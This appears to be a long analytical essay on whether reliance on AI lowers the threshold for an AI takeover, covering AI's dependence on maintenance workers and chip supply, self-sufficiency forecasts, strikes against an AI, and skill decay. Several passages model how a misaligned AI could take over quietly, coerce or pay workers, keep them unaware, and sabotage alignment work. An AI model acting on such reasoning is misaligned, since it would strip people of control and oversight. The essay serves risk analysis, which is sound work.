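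The analogies with hens and mice also don't fit the systems that matter most for the lowered-threshold thesis. A system that can take over only because it already runs the power grid isn't as far above people in ability as people are above mice. It may still need a bank to honour its payments or an official to believe its story, and legal title can hinder it in those situations.

### When does title add a barrier of its own?

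A government can hand a job to AI without losing control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the influence people have at a given moment from their chance of avoiding a permanent loss of it. People could leave nearly every decision to AI and still be able to replace the systems and change the rules. In this account, people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and any realistic way to regain it. Formal authority could survive that loss, so people may have lost control even if the constitution still puts them in charge.

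A practical test is what would happen if someone with the legal right ordered an AI system's removal. When the Pentagon gave such an order, other companies had models ready and its staff carried out the switch, though it took seven months. Suppose instead that a central bank's payments run on AI and no other system could take over for a year. The governor may have an undisputed right to dismiss the AI provider, but using it would leave people unable to buy food. If the governor can't use the right, and the AI system can work that out, the right adds very little to the takeover threshold.

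The result would be different if the central bank had a slower payments system that its own staff could start within two days. After an order to remove the AI, commercial banks would switch to the slower system, a court could freeze suspicious transfers, and police could enter the data centre. A misaligned AI would have to deceive or defeat all of them as well as the governor. Legal title adds a barrier here because it leads them to act together. This works only if they are people, or machines that obey people, and can do their part without the AI they are trying to remove.

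A title that has lost its effect can become useful again. For most of the period from the late twelfth century to 1868, military rulers called shoguns governed Japan while the emperor kept his formal position. In January 1868, troops led by two domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, fought the last shogun's larger army near Kyoto and raised the emperor's banner. Some of the shogun's allies abandoned him, and within months he had surrendered his capital. The emperor's title helped draw those allies away, but only because Satsuma and Chōshū had soldiers and rifles that the shogun didn't control.

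## Can AI systems do without the people who maintain and supply them?

AI models run on machines that people build, power and repair. Skeptics of the lowered-threshold thesis think this keeps the takeover threshold high, however much a society comes to depend on its AI. A system that had seized control of the banks and the police would still need people to repair its cooling pumps. In Emerson's theory, one side's power is the other side's dependence, so the pump mechanics would have some power over the AI.

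A lasting takeover might require self-sufficient AI, which could maintain and copy itself without people. Most of the published debate is about how soon AI could become self-sufficient, but whether it would need to be self-sufficient to rule matters more here.

### What a model needs, from minutes to years

Cooling is the most urgent need, because chips packed closely together overheat within minutes without it. On July 19, 2022, when parts of London passed 40°C, cooling failures forced Google and Oracle to shut down machines in their data centres there. Electricity is the next most urgent need. If the grid fails, batteries power a data centre for a few minutes until its diesel generators start, and the generators typically have fuel for a day or two.

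The grid needs constant attention. Automatic controls correct small imbalances within seconds, but people in control rooms handle the larger ones, and crews repair the lines after storms. Many power stations can't start without outside electricity. After mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, engineers had to restore the grid in stages, using hydroelectric plants that can start alone and power from France and Morocco.

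| Time before a shortage hurts | What the AI needs | Who provides it now | How many suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Cooling and grid electricity | Data-centre technicians, control-room staff | Many, but each site relies on its local grid |
| Days to weeks | Fuel, storm repairs | Drivers, pipeline staff, line crews | Many |
| Months | Pumps, fans, power supplies, transformers | Factory workers, electricians | Many for small parts, few for the largest transformers |
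| Years | New chips | Engineers and technicians in fabrication plants | One company makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips |
| Years | Refined silicon, gallium and rare earths | Miners, refinery workers, ships' crews | China does most of the refining |

Supply is most concentrated in the last two rows. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. According to *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025), Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all of them in Taiwan. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the machines that print the finest patterns on the silicon. China refines 80–90% of the world's silicon, gallium and rare earths. Data centres also need large amounts of ordinary materials. One very large campus can contain nearly as much copper as a midsize mine produces in a year,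 and cooling can take millions of gallons of water a day.

Some of the bottlenecks are tiny. Much of the world's purest quartz, which is used to make crucibles for melting silicon, comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene flooded the town in September 2024 and stopped the mines. One of the two operators was producing again about two weeks later, but only because people had cleared the roads and restored the power.

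An AI could go longest without the parts of its supply chain that have the fewest suppliers. If everyone at TSMC walked out, the chips already in data centres would keep running for years. A data centre might lose power after the next storm if its local grid crew walked out, but there are thousands of other crews, and the model could run somewhere else.

### What if everyone died?

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone by default, wrote that losing a conflict with such a system would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling dead within the same second. The research group AI Impacts replied that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone fell dead in a world like today's, the AI would not survive either, because the power stations would lose their operators and the chip industry would lose its engineers, many of whom have knowledge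 that nobody has written down.

AI Impacts gives the working life of a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI, as about five to seven years. Take six years, suppose that the ages of the chips in use run evenly from zero to six, and stop all replacements. The share still working after t years is

1 − t ÷ 6

so half the fleet is gone after three years and all of it after six.

A real fleet would probably last longer. Companies have been buying more chips each year, so most chips are young. If purchases had doubled annually, about 89% of the chips would still work after three years, and half after five. Critics of the argument think a chip could last for decades if kept clean and cool. An AI with no customers left could also keep most of its chips as spares.

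Power or cooling would almost certainly fail before the chips did. Gas-fired stations need pipelines and coal-fired ones need deliveries. Dams and solar panels could keep producing electricity for much longer, but the grid that carries it to the data centres would probably collapse within days or weeks if nobody balanced or repaired it. So the chip calculation gives an upper limit on how long the AI would last if it had made no preparations.

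An AI could prepare to do without these people. AI Impacts answers that an AI wanting to be confident of running the whole supply chain would have to practise first, and that people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than one lying about its goals. The AI might instead enslave or persuade the right workers until it had learned their skills, but they live all over the world, and winning over all of them looks harder than winning over a chosen few. A reader objected in a comment on the post that its author had missed obvious partial remedies because he or she had never tried to approach these problems as an AI determined to solve them would.

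The argument also assumes that the AI has long-term goals and so needs to survive. AI Impacts admits that an AI might not have such goals, and notes that some people kill others and then themselves. An AI that misjudged its own skills could unintentionally destroy itself too. The argument is therefore much less reassuring about a reckless AI than about a patient, competent one.

RAND, an American research institute, reached a similar requirement by another route in 2025. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. Detonating all 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination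 of diseases might kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team thought a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

In every case the AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to get people's help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to survive and operate "without human maintainers," in The Sociable's wording. The RAND team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail, because causing extinction takes further work after society has started to collapse.

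RAND was asking about extinction, which would be much harder for an AI to achieve than takeover. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that once people have lost control, the AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans. On this view, an AI could take over before it had automated its supply chain.

### Ten years or fifty?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed self-sufficiency as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence," a term people use loosely (*Self-sufficient AI*, 2026). Her definition includes all the chips, power plants, mines and robots that AI systems would need to keep copying themselves indefinitely. She thinks such a system might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten.

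In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance that AI systems could do without human maintenance and supplies within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

#### Hands and repair

Cotra pointed out that manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. They aren't very useful yet, and she suspects that their software limits them more than their hardware does. If so, better AI could use robots that already exist.

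Lee thinks robot bodies are a serious problem too. Robots can dance fairly easily, but they struggle to pick something up without crushing it, which takes exactly the right amount of force. Humans judge that force with the many touch sensors in their hands. Clara Collier, who moderated, brought up the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack even the sensors needed to collect training data for a good sense of touch. The usual reply is that other sensors might make up for the missing ones, as laser and radar make up for the limits of cameras on self-driving cars. Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if somebody redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

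He put more weight on durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose factories build 10,000 robots this year and double their output every year. By the end of the tenth year they have built

10,000 × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 10.2 million

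robots. If none has worn out, that could be a workforce large enough for Cotra's forecast. If each robot lasts only a week and nobody can repair it, the 5.12 million robots built in the tenth year keep fewer than 100,000 working at any one time. The two forecasters could agree entirely on how fast production grows and still disagree a hundredfold about the result.

#### The last one per cent

Lee expects simpler machines to take over 95–99% of most jobs and people to keep the rest, such as carrying a box of parts to a robot that can't walk. He visited a company whose delivery robots already worked well on pavements. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but its robots were still not everywhere. He said Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99% of situations a decade ago, but fixing the remaining errors took years longer than anyone could have predicted.

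Those examples show how slowly machines spread when they have to earn a profit on public streets, but they come from years when people did nearly all the engineering. Cotra expects AI to become much more intelligent and to help automate the physical work. If that happens, the record of sidewalk robots may be a poor guide to how fast later machines will spread, though factories and mines would still take time to build.

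Lee and Cotra's other big disagreement was about tacit knowledge. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. His reason was that thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replied that companies will want to train AI on this knowledge, because chip production can't keep up with demand and there is money in expanding it. Cotra added that a sufficiently capable AI might read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

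Collier wondered about the thousands of more mundane components further up the supply chain, since automating the production of each one offers less reward. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots could do this work. Developers trained one system on a broad range of text to write essays and answer history questions, instead of building a separate system for each, and she expects physical work to go the same way. It might, but a language model can train on text that people have already written, and nobody has an equally large record of what people's hands feel while they repair a pump.

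Cotra also thinks robots may not be the first way AI systems manage without people. A superintelligent system could direct laboratory work on tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which would bypass much of today's industry. Lee did not rule this out, but thought such machines could take decades to develop.

### Where robots stood in late 2026

Robots had improved quickly by the end of 2026, though mostly at short tasks. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) released a model that could plan jobs lasting several minutes and let robots work in teams. A companion model controlled the robots' movements. With one type of robotic hand, it succeeded at unscrewing a light bulb 92% of the time, but at tying a rubbish bag only 44% of the time and at screwing in a bulb only 36% of the time, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

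*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the next version on November 10, a model meant to be more dexterous and reliable. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks and found success rates 30–100% higher than the earlier model's and speeds 20–30% higher. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (凤凰网, 2026) gives some of the individual scores. The success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for moving a hanging cup to a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

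The company also tried the model in car factories. It worked with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik to put humanoid robots on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany (Gasgoo, *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate*, 2026). The robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into the right containers, with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, and 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line ran.

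If the 96% is a rate per bracket, a robot that moves 1,000 brackets in a shift gets 40 of them wrong, and somebody has to sort those out. Repairs are less forgiving, because they consist of many steps. A repair with twenty steps, each with a 96% chance of going right, succeeds with probability

0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44

unless the robot notices its mistakes and tries again. Many real repairs also happen in places much less tidy than a car plant.

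Cotra had said that complete stagnation in general-purpose robotics over the next few years would make her expect self-sufficiency later, but the field has not stagnated. Lee wanted to see how many robots companies make, what they cost and how easily they can be repaired, and the Google DeepMind results cover none of this. Politics may also slow the growth in the number of robots. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reported that the United States had moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots, and many of the robot bodies that could run Google's software come from China.

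Robots could eventually speed up production by building more robots. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* mostly leaves that possibility aside, on the grounds that it would matter only after companies had deployed many capable robots.

### How little would an AI need to rebuild?

An AI that outlived humanity would have the buildings, the warehouses full of spare parts and all the chips that people left behind. In an online discussion among people who study AI risk, one participant estimated that the smallest workable base would be a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots about as capable as people. The participant thought it would be quite hard to assemble this base within a year, because there were too few robots, but not especially hard once AI had spread further through the economy.

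Another participant in these discussions proposed a much smaller starting point, a single chip running an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, attached to a solar panel, with two robots that the AI controls remotely. The robots would scavenge more chips and panels, and each set would run another copy of the AI. Solar panels can last thirty years, and homes and data centres contain hundreds of millions of usable chips, so the AI would have a long time to learn how to make new chips. It could also use a simpler method than the human industry does. Electron beams can draw very fine circuits without ASML's elaborate machines. They are far too slow to be profitable, but an AI with no competitors could make up for the slowness by filling enormous buildings with electron-beam machines.

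The strongest objection came from a skeptic who argued that the electrical grid would collapse within days, leaving the AI no time to rebuild anything. The reply was that this AI wouldn't use the grid. The skeptic then agreed that the AI could probably restore the supply chain, though slowly and with difficulty.

The agreement depends on a generous assumption about hardware. Today's leading models run on many chips linked together, and no leading model fits on a chip scavenged from somebody's games computer. Future AI may need far less, but that is a guess. The robots also have to reproduce faster than they break. If a robot lasts L days and takes b days of robot labour to build, including the hunt for parts, the population grows only when

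L > b

Lee's robot lasts only a week before its elbow wears out, so it would have to build its own replacement in less than a week. If robots can repair each other, a robot's working life (L) could be years. Growing from two robots to about a million takes nineteen doublings, which would take just under ten years if each doubling took six months and 38 years if each took two years.

The first estimate matters more for the lowered-threshold thesis, because it changes with how people use AI. So does Cotra's milestone. An AI might be capable of running a power station and still not be self-sufficient, because people had never let it operate the robots that maintain one. Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition. It also means that the maintenance barrier depends partly on how much people rely on AI, whereas the skeptics' argument needs the two to be independent. The barrier gets lower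 with every power station, mine and chip plant that comes to run without staff, though handing payroll to AI doesn't change it.

### Ruling people instead of replacing them

AI could take over a society without killing its members. Cotra grants that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while relying on people for important physical work. The systems could also manipulate or coerce people into building whatever the systems needed to become self-sufficient, perhaps in secret.

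In their debate, Cotra and Lee discussed a society in which AI supplies the knowledge and people wearing cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. Lee thought this would be possible in principle a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, provided people were willing, which he hoped they wouldn't be. So although his median forecast for AI self-sufficiency is fifty years, he thinks an AI could run things sooner.

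Rulers have always depended on the people they ruled. Around 1900, about a thousand members of the Indian Civil Service, nearly all of them British, administered well over 200 million people. Indians grew the food, ran the trains, collected the taxes and made up most of the army. Mohandas Gandhi argued in *Hind Swaraj* (1909) that the British held India only because Indians cooperated with them. In 1920 he began leading a mass campaign to withdraw that cooperation, and the British left in 1947.

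Weber's argument about slaves is a problem for the skeptic, because it implies that human maintenance workers wouldn't automatically control an AI just by being indispensable to it. They would have bargaining power, but how much would depend on the details of the bargain.

#### Who suffers first?

Workers who control electricity can win a strike quickly. In May 1974, loyalists in Northern Ireland went on strike against a new government in which Protestants and Catholics shared power. Power-station workers cut the electricity supply, and the British army lacked the expertise to run the stations without them. The government collapsed after two weeks.

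A strike against an AI would work in the same way if people could hold out longer without the AI than it could without them. Suppose a society can last a week without its AI systems before food runs short, and the data centres have generator fuel for two days. Cutting the power would then favour the people if it reached every data centre where the AI could run, including those abroad. A strike at the chip plants would fail because, in the simplest version of the chip calculation, the AI would lose half its capacity only after three years, and people would run out of food in the first fortnight.

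So TSMC, a well-known bottleneck in the chip supply, gives people little leverage in a short crisis. Their fastest option is to cut the power to data centres, but this becomes less effective if AI also runs the grid or if data centres build their own power plants, as some already do. Having fallbacks for the work AI does helps people hold out for longer.

An AI can also survive an interruption that would kill a person, because a model stored on a disk is unchanged after a month without electricity. People would have to use that month to delete the copies or replace the model. If they only waited for it to offer better terms, they would give up most of what the strike had won.

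#### How many have to refuse?

A strike fails if the AI can find enough other people to do the work. If N people could do it and the AI needs m of them, the strike succeeds only when more than N − m refuse. In the table, N is 100 million.

| Workers the AI needs | Share who must refuse |
|---|---|
| 10 million | More than 90% |
| 1 million | More than 99% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.9% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.999% |

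Neither Cotra nor Lee knew how many people it takes to keep today's AI population going, but Cotra guessed tens of millions and Lee agreed. Lee doubted the number could fall to a few thousand before robots replaced people altogether, because the jobs are scattered. If a mine in Chile has one task that its robots can't do, somebody has to be in Chile to do it. Cotra worries most about the point when an AI needs only thousands of people, or hundreds, because a small group of willing or coerced helpers could then be enough. She would like somebody to map the whole supply chain and track the number over time.

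Specialists have much more leverage than the table implies. If only 12,000 people can run a certain kind of plant and it needs 10,000 of them, a strike works once more than 2,000 refuse, or about 17%. An AI that could talk an untrained person through the job by earpiece would remove this leverage, because N, the number of people who can do the job, would rise from 12,000 to nearly everybody, even if the number of workers needed stayed the same.

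Specialists can lose a strike even when no AI is guiding their replacements. In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work kept a reduced schedule of flights going while the government trained replacements. The strikers were hard to replace, but less so than they had thought, and the government was willing to put up with the disruption.

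Coercing workers would be harder for an AI than it was for Reagan or the British in India, because unless the armed forces are automated, the AI would need human guards, who could also refuse. Paying workers would be easier. An AI that controlled a large company's bank account could offer good wages to the people it needed most, and each of them would have to weigh the money against joining a strike that might fail anyway.

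#### Would the workers know?

All of this assumes that workers know there is something to strike against. A technician in a data centre replaces a failed part after seeing a request on a screen. The request might come from a manager, a program that a manager set up years ago, or an AI that no longer answers to any manager, and the technician would do the same repair in each case. Engineers at TSMC make chips for many customers and have little reason to ask what the chips will run.

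People have done secret work on a huge scale without knowing what it was for. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the United States was enriching uranium for an atomic bomb. Young women sat at control panels and kept needles within the right range, and most of them learned what they had been making only when the bomb fell on Hiroshima. Their supervisors and the government knew. If an AI controlled the messages that workers received, there might be no human above the technicians who knew the purpose of the work.

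The Northern Irish strikers knew which government they wanted to bring down. If an AI seized power openly, its maintenance workers would also know what they were opposing, and they would have a strong reason to act together while they could still cut the power. But an AI that took control without announcing it could leave them in their usual jobs at their usual pay, and its dependence on them would not give them a reason to stop working.

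## Is there time to adapt before dependence can be exploited?

A strike against an AI system works only if people can hold out without it for long enough, and that time may shrink every year as experienced staff retire and managers stop paying for unused equipment. Skeptics of the lowered-threshold thesis can accept this and still think people have time to fix the problem. They expect AI to take over essential services slowly, and people to notice and repair a decaying fallback before a misaligned system could take advantage.

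Whether they are right depends on how long people would need to restore a fallback and how fast AI capability and reliance on AI are growing. Much of the disagreement about the thesis comes from different estimates of these two things.

### An example with 90 days of supplies

Suppose a hospital group uses AI to order its drugs and dressings. If the AI stopped today, staff could get a manual ordering system working in 30 days, and the group's stocks and reserves would last 90. That leaves 60 days to spare. But each year some of the people who know the manual procedures leave, nobody updates the supplier lists, and the substitution time doubles. After t years it is

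τ = 30 × 2^t

days, or 60 days after one year and 120 after two. It passes 90 days after about 1.6 years, or 19 months. From then on, the hospitals would run out of supplies before the manual system was ready, even if the AI had not become any more capable in the meantime.

More generally, if reserves cover S days and the substitution time starts at τ₀ and doubles every T years, the margin lasts for

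T × log₂(S ÷ τ₀)

years. The answer varies enormously with T.

| Substitution time doubles every | Margin lasts, with 90 days of reserves | Margin lasts, with 180 days of reserves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1 year | 19 months | 31 months |
| 2 years | 3.2 years | 5.2 years |
| 5 years | 7.9 years | 12.9 years |
| 10 years | 15.8 years | 25.8 years |
| Never (staff maintain the fallback) | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |

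Doubling the reserves adds only one doubling time before the margin is gone, or six months if the fallback decays quickly. The group might also cut its stocks because the AI forecasts demand so well, and the margin would then run out sooner. If reserves halved each year while the substitution time doubled, the margin would be gone in under ten months.

People also have to notice the problem and fix it within the margin. If an audit finds it after six months, the board takes another six to approve the money, and training takes nine, the manual system is ready again after 21 months. That is two months too late if the substitution time doubles every year, and 17 months early if it doubles every two years.

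### Will AI spread slowly?

The best-known argument that there will be time to adapt is in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. A new AI method changes nothing in a hospital until somebody turns it into a product, the hospital buys it and the staff change how they work, and each step takes time. Electricity's productivity gains took nearly forty years to appear after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign whole buildings to benefit.

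Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. They reviewed about 50 kinds of system that make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most used statistical techniques that were decades old. Hospitals have good reason to be cautious too. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

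If essential services adopt AI this slowly, T might be five or ten years, which gives even a slow institution time to act. Faster AI progress wouldn't necessarily change that. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if AI learns to improve itself, because many of the limits lie outside the AI. For example, air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

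Some of their evidence is now more than two years old. They cited a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. They also wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, and said the adoption rate should be watched. The Pentagon used Claude in a war within a year of signing the contract, which looks like rapid adoption in a consequential task, even if analysts used it mostly for summaries.

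The original essay also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that much of it is classified and it needs separate analysis. This is a serious gap for the skeptic, because rulers have lost power to those who supplied their soldiers far more often than to those who supplied their food or fuel.

Slow adoption delays the route to takeover that the thesis describes, because a system can't exploit its job at a hospital until the hospital has given it that job. But slow adoption doesn't protect against outside attackers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that someone who wants to misuse AI doesn't have to wait for organisations to change their habits. A misaligned system that breaks into a hospital's network doesn't have to wait either.

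### How quickly do people lose the skill?

The human fallback can decay faster than AI spreads, since people may stop learning a job once they expect AI to do it. People can also lose skills they already have. The best-known recent evidence comes from four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to AI in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a relative fall of 21%.

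The study had no control group, so the fall may have happened because the doctors were busier or saw different patients after the AI arrived. It also didn't test how quickly they would regain their skill with practice. Still, a fall of this size within three months is alarming even if only half of it was due to the AI.

Other studies, several of them brought together in *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), suggest that the type of skill matters a lot. Students who practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4 for four 90-minute sessions scored 17% lower than other students in an exam without it, but students whose version gave hints rather than answers did no worse. This is evidence about failing to learn a skill rather than losing one, but falling back on people also requires new staff who can learn the skills. Among airline pilots with long experience of autopilots, hand-flying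 skills held up well, but 38% of the pilots failed basic tests of whether they knew what was happening to the aircraft.

Park and colleagues convert such results into a rate of forgetting, β. If people hand over all the work and skill fades exponentially, it halves every

ln 2 ÷ β

weeks or months, depending on the unit of β. Now suppose, as a rough guess, that halving the remaining skill doubles the time people need to restore a fallback. Then the halving time is also T, and the hospital example gives these margins:

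| Skill | Rate of forgetting (β) | Skill halves in | 90-day reserves are enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding adenomas without AI | 0.02 a week | 8 months | 13 months |
| Finding one's way without GPS | 0.01 a month | 5.8 years | 9 years |
| Pilots' awareness of the flight | 0.002 a month | 29 years | 46 years |

These rates are shaky. Park and colleagues inferred the GPS rate from a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory, but a correlation doesn't measure the size of a decline. For the pilots, they treated a 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of skill. The table also leaves out people who retire or never join the profession. Still, it suggests that no single answer fits all of society, because a clinic could lose its margin in about a year while an airline could keep its margin for decades.

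People can also respond badly when automation fails even though they still have the skill. Wickens's *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias* summarises over fifty years of research as showing that the more of a job a machine does, the better things go while it works and the worse people respond when it fails. Wickens also coauthored a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that found this pattern. People stop watching a process that seems to run itself. When it fails, they don't know what the machine was doing, so they step in late, do the wrong thing or do nothing. If the machine is very reliable, they may never have seen it fail before.

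Warnings don't necessarily bring people's attention back. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how Tesla's president tested Autopilot in 2016 and became so absorbed in emails and calls that he missed his exits. Weeks later, a driver who was watching a film ignored several alerts and died in the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot. Regulators eventually found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts, but no training for drivers. Four months later regulators opened an investigation into whether the update had worked.

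How an organisation trains people also matters. Kahn and colleagues contrast the US Army, whose policies for the Patriot missile system favoured trusting the machine, with the Navy, whose policies for the Aegis system favoured the crew's judgement. Both approaches have led to deaths. Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003, and in 1988 an Aegis crew shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard after misreading data the system had reported correctly. So people can also make terrible mistakes when the fallback is their own judgement, and they will probably make more of them when they are under stress and out of practice.

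### A model in which skill collapses

Park and colleagues went further than estimating how fast skills fade. They built a model in which skill can collapse suddenly once AI is good enough. Let H be people's skill, q the share of the work they hand to AI, and A the AI's capability, all between 0 and 1. Then

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − q) − βHq

dq/dt = γ(A − H)q(1 − q) + δq²(1 − q)

In the first equation, people learn by doing the work they keep, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. They forget in proportion to the work they hand over. In the second, people hand over more when the AI is better than they are and when others are doing the same. The small constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill left relearn very slowly.

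In simulations of 100 people, average skill stayed above 0.80 as long as the AI's capability was below 0.80. Skill was 0.59 at a capability of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90, and 0.05 at 0.95. The fall was steepest at a capability of about 0.85, though this threshold ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 under different assumptions.

In the model, a few plausible assumptions about learning and forgetting can produce a sudden collapse. This makes Christiano's danger point more believable, because years of mild decline would not rule out a steep drop. But nobody has observed such a threshold, and Park and colleagues call it a hypothesis derived from the model. The threshold also depends on the model's details. In the equations alone, a fully skilled population is stable until the AI's capability reaches 1. In the simulation, random variation tips people into dependence earlier, so the collapse comes near 0.85.

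The 0.85 figure also can't show when the danger begins. Park and colleagues estimated A by dividing AI scores on four professional and academic tests by human experts' scores, which put GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023. Taken literally, that would mean lawyers and doctors passed the threshold more than three years ago. The paper treats such scores as upper bounds, since tests can overstate real competence. The model also fits school maths results from 15 countries well, but that fit uses internet use as a proxy for delegation and tests gradual decline at most.

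Park and colleagues' model probably overestimates how long it takes to recover a lost skill. They conclude that a society that delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice to regain it, because skill grows only from the little that remains. But a lost skill can come back quickly if people elsewhere have kept it. In 2015, the US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars after years without the course, partly out of concern that an enemy might disable GPS. The Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching the subject, helped design the new course.

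### Would people notice in time?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues for waiting because he expects people to understand a gradual loss of human influence much better once it has begun. He also expects them to respond more effectively than they could today, with powerful AI to help them and a strong reason to act if everyone stood to lose. He adds that millions of AI systems could work on alignment in the meantime, so a mild misalignment might not last. Either the systems would be trustworthy enough to make progress, or they would be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which is the familiar takeover problem.

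He explicitly excludes takeover from this argument. He says that by the time that risk is obvious, it may be too late to respond, and that powerful AI systems would be resisting the response. His optimism can still apply to the growth of dependence, which is visible as it happens. For example, a government can count the hospitals that still have a manual ordering system without waiting for an AI to misbehave.

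But people can misread a visible problem. Between 1999 and 2015, faulty accounting software at Britain's Post Office reported shortfalls that didn't exist, and the authorities prosecuted 736 people who ran its branches. As Kahn and colleagues note, it was unlikely that so many had turned to theft, but officials found that easier to believe than a software fault.

Some researchers use the term "disempowerment spiral" for a threat that damages people's ability to respond to it. A criminal gang can take over a city this way by frightening witnesses and bribing detectives, so that each investigation is weaker than the one before. The city may lose any realistic chance of recovery long before the gang controls everything. With AI, the spiral could start innocently, when an office hands its work to AI and keeps fewer people who could tell whether the AI was doing it properly.

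In an online discussion of gradual disempowerment, one participant compared the loss of an organisation's abilities to a bank failure, which happens slowly and then all at once, because nobody can be sure the organisation can still do something until it tries. Silicon Valley Bank's bonds had been losing value for a year or more while the bank kept paying everyone who asked for their money. Then customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day, and it couldn't pay. A manual ordering system unused since 2022 may have a similar hidden problem, such as instructions in which half the phone numbers are wrong.

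Another participant was more hopeful, arguing that people ignore a danger while it is hypothetical, but institutions respond forcefully once it does real harm, as governments did on airport security after September 11. This participant worried most about a threat that would do no damage at first and then do all of it at once. Small AI failures would help by prompting people to repair their fallbacks while they still could.

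### How fast is AI improving?

Progress in AI capabilities seems to have sped up. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that scores on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

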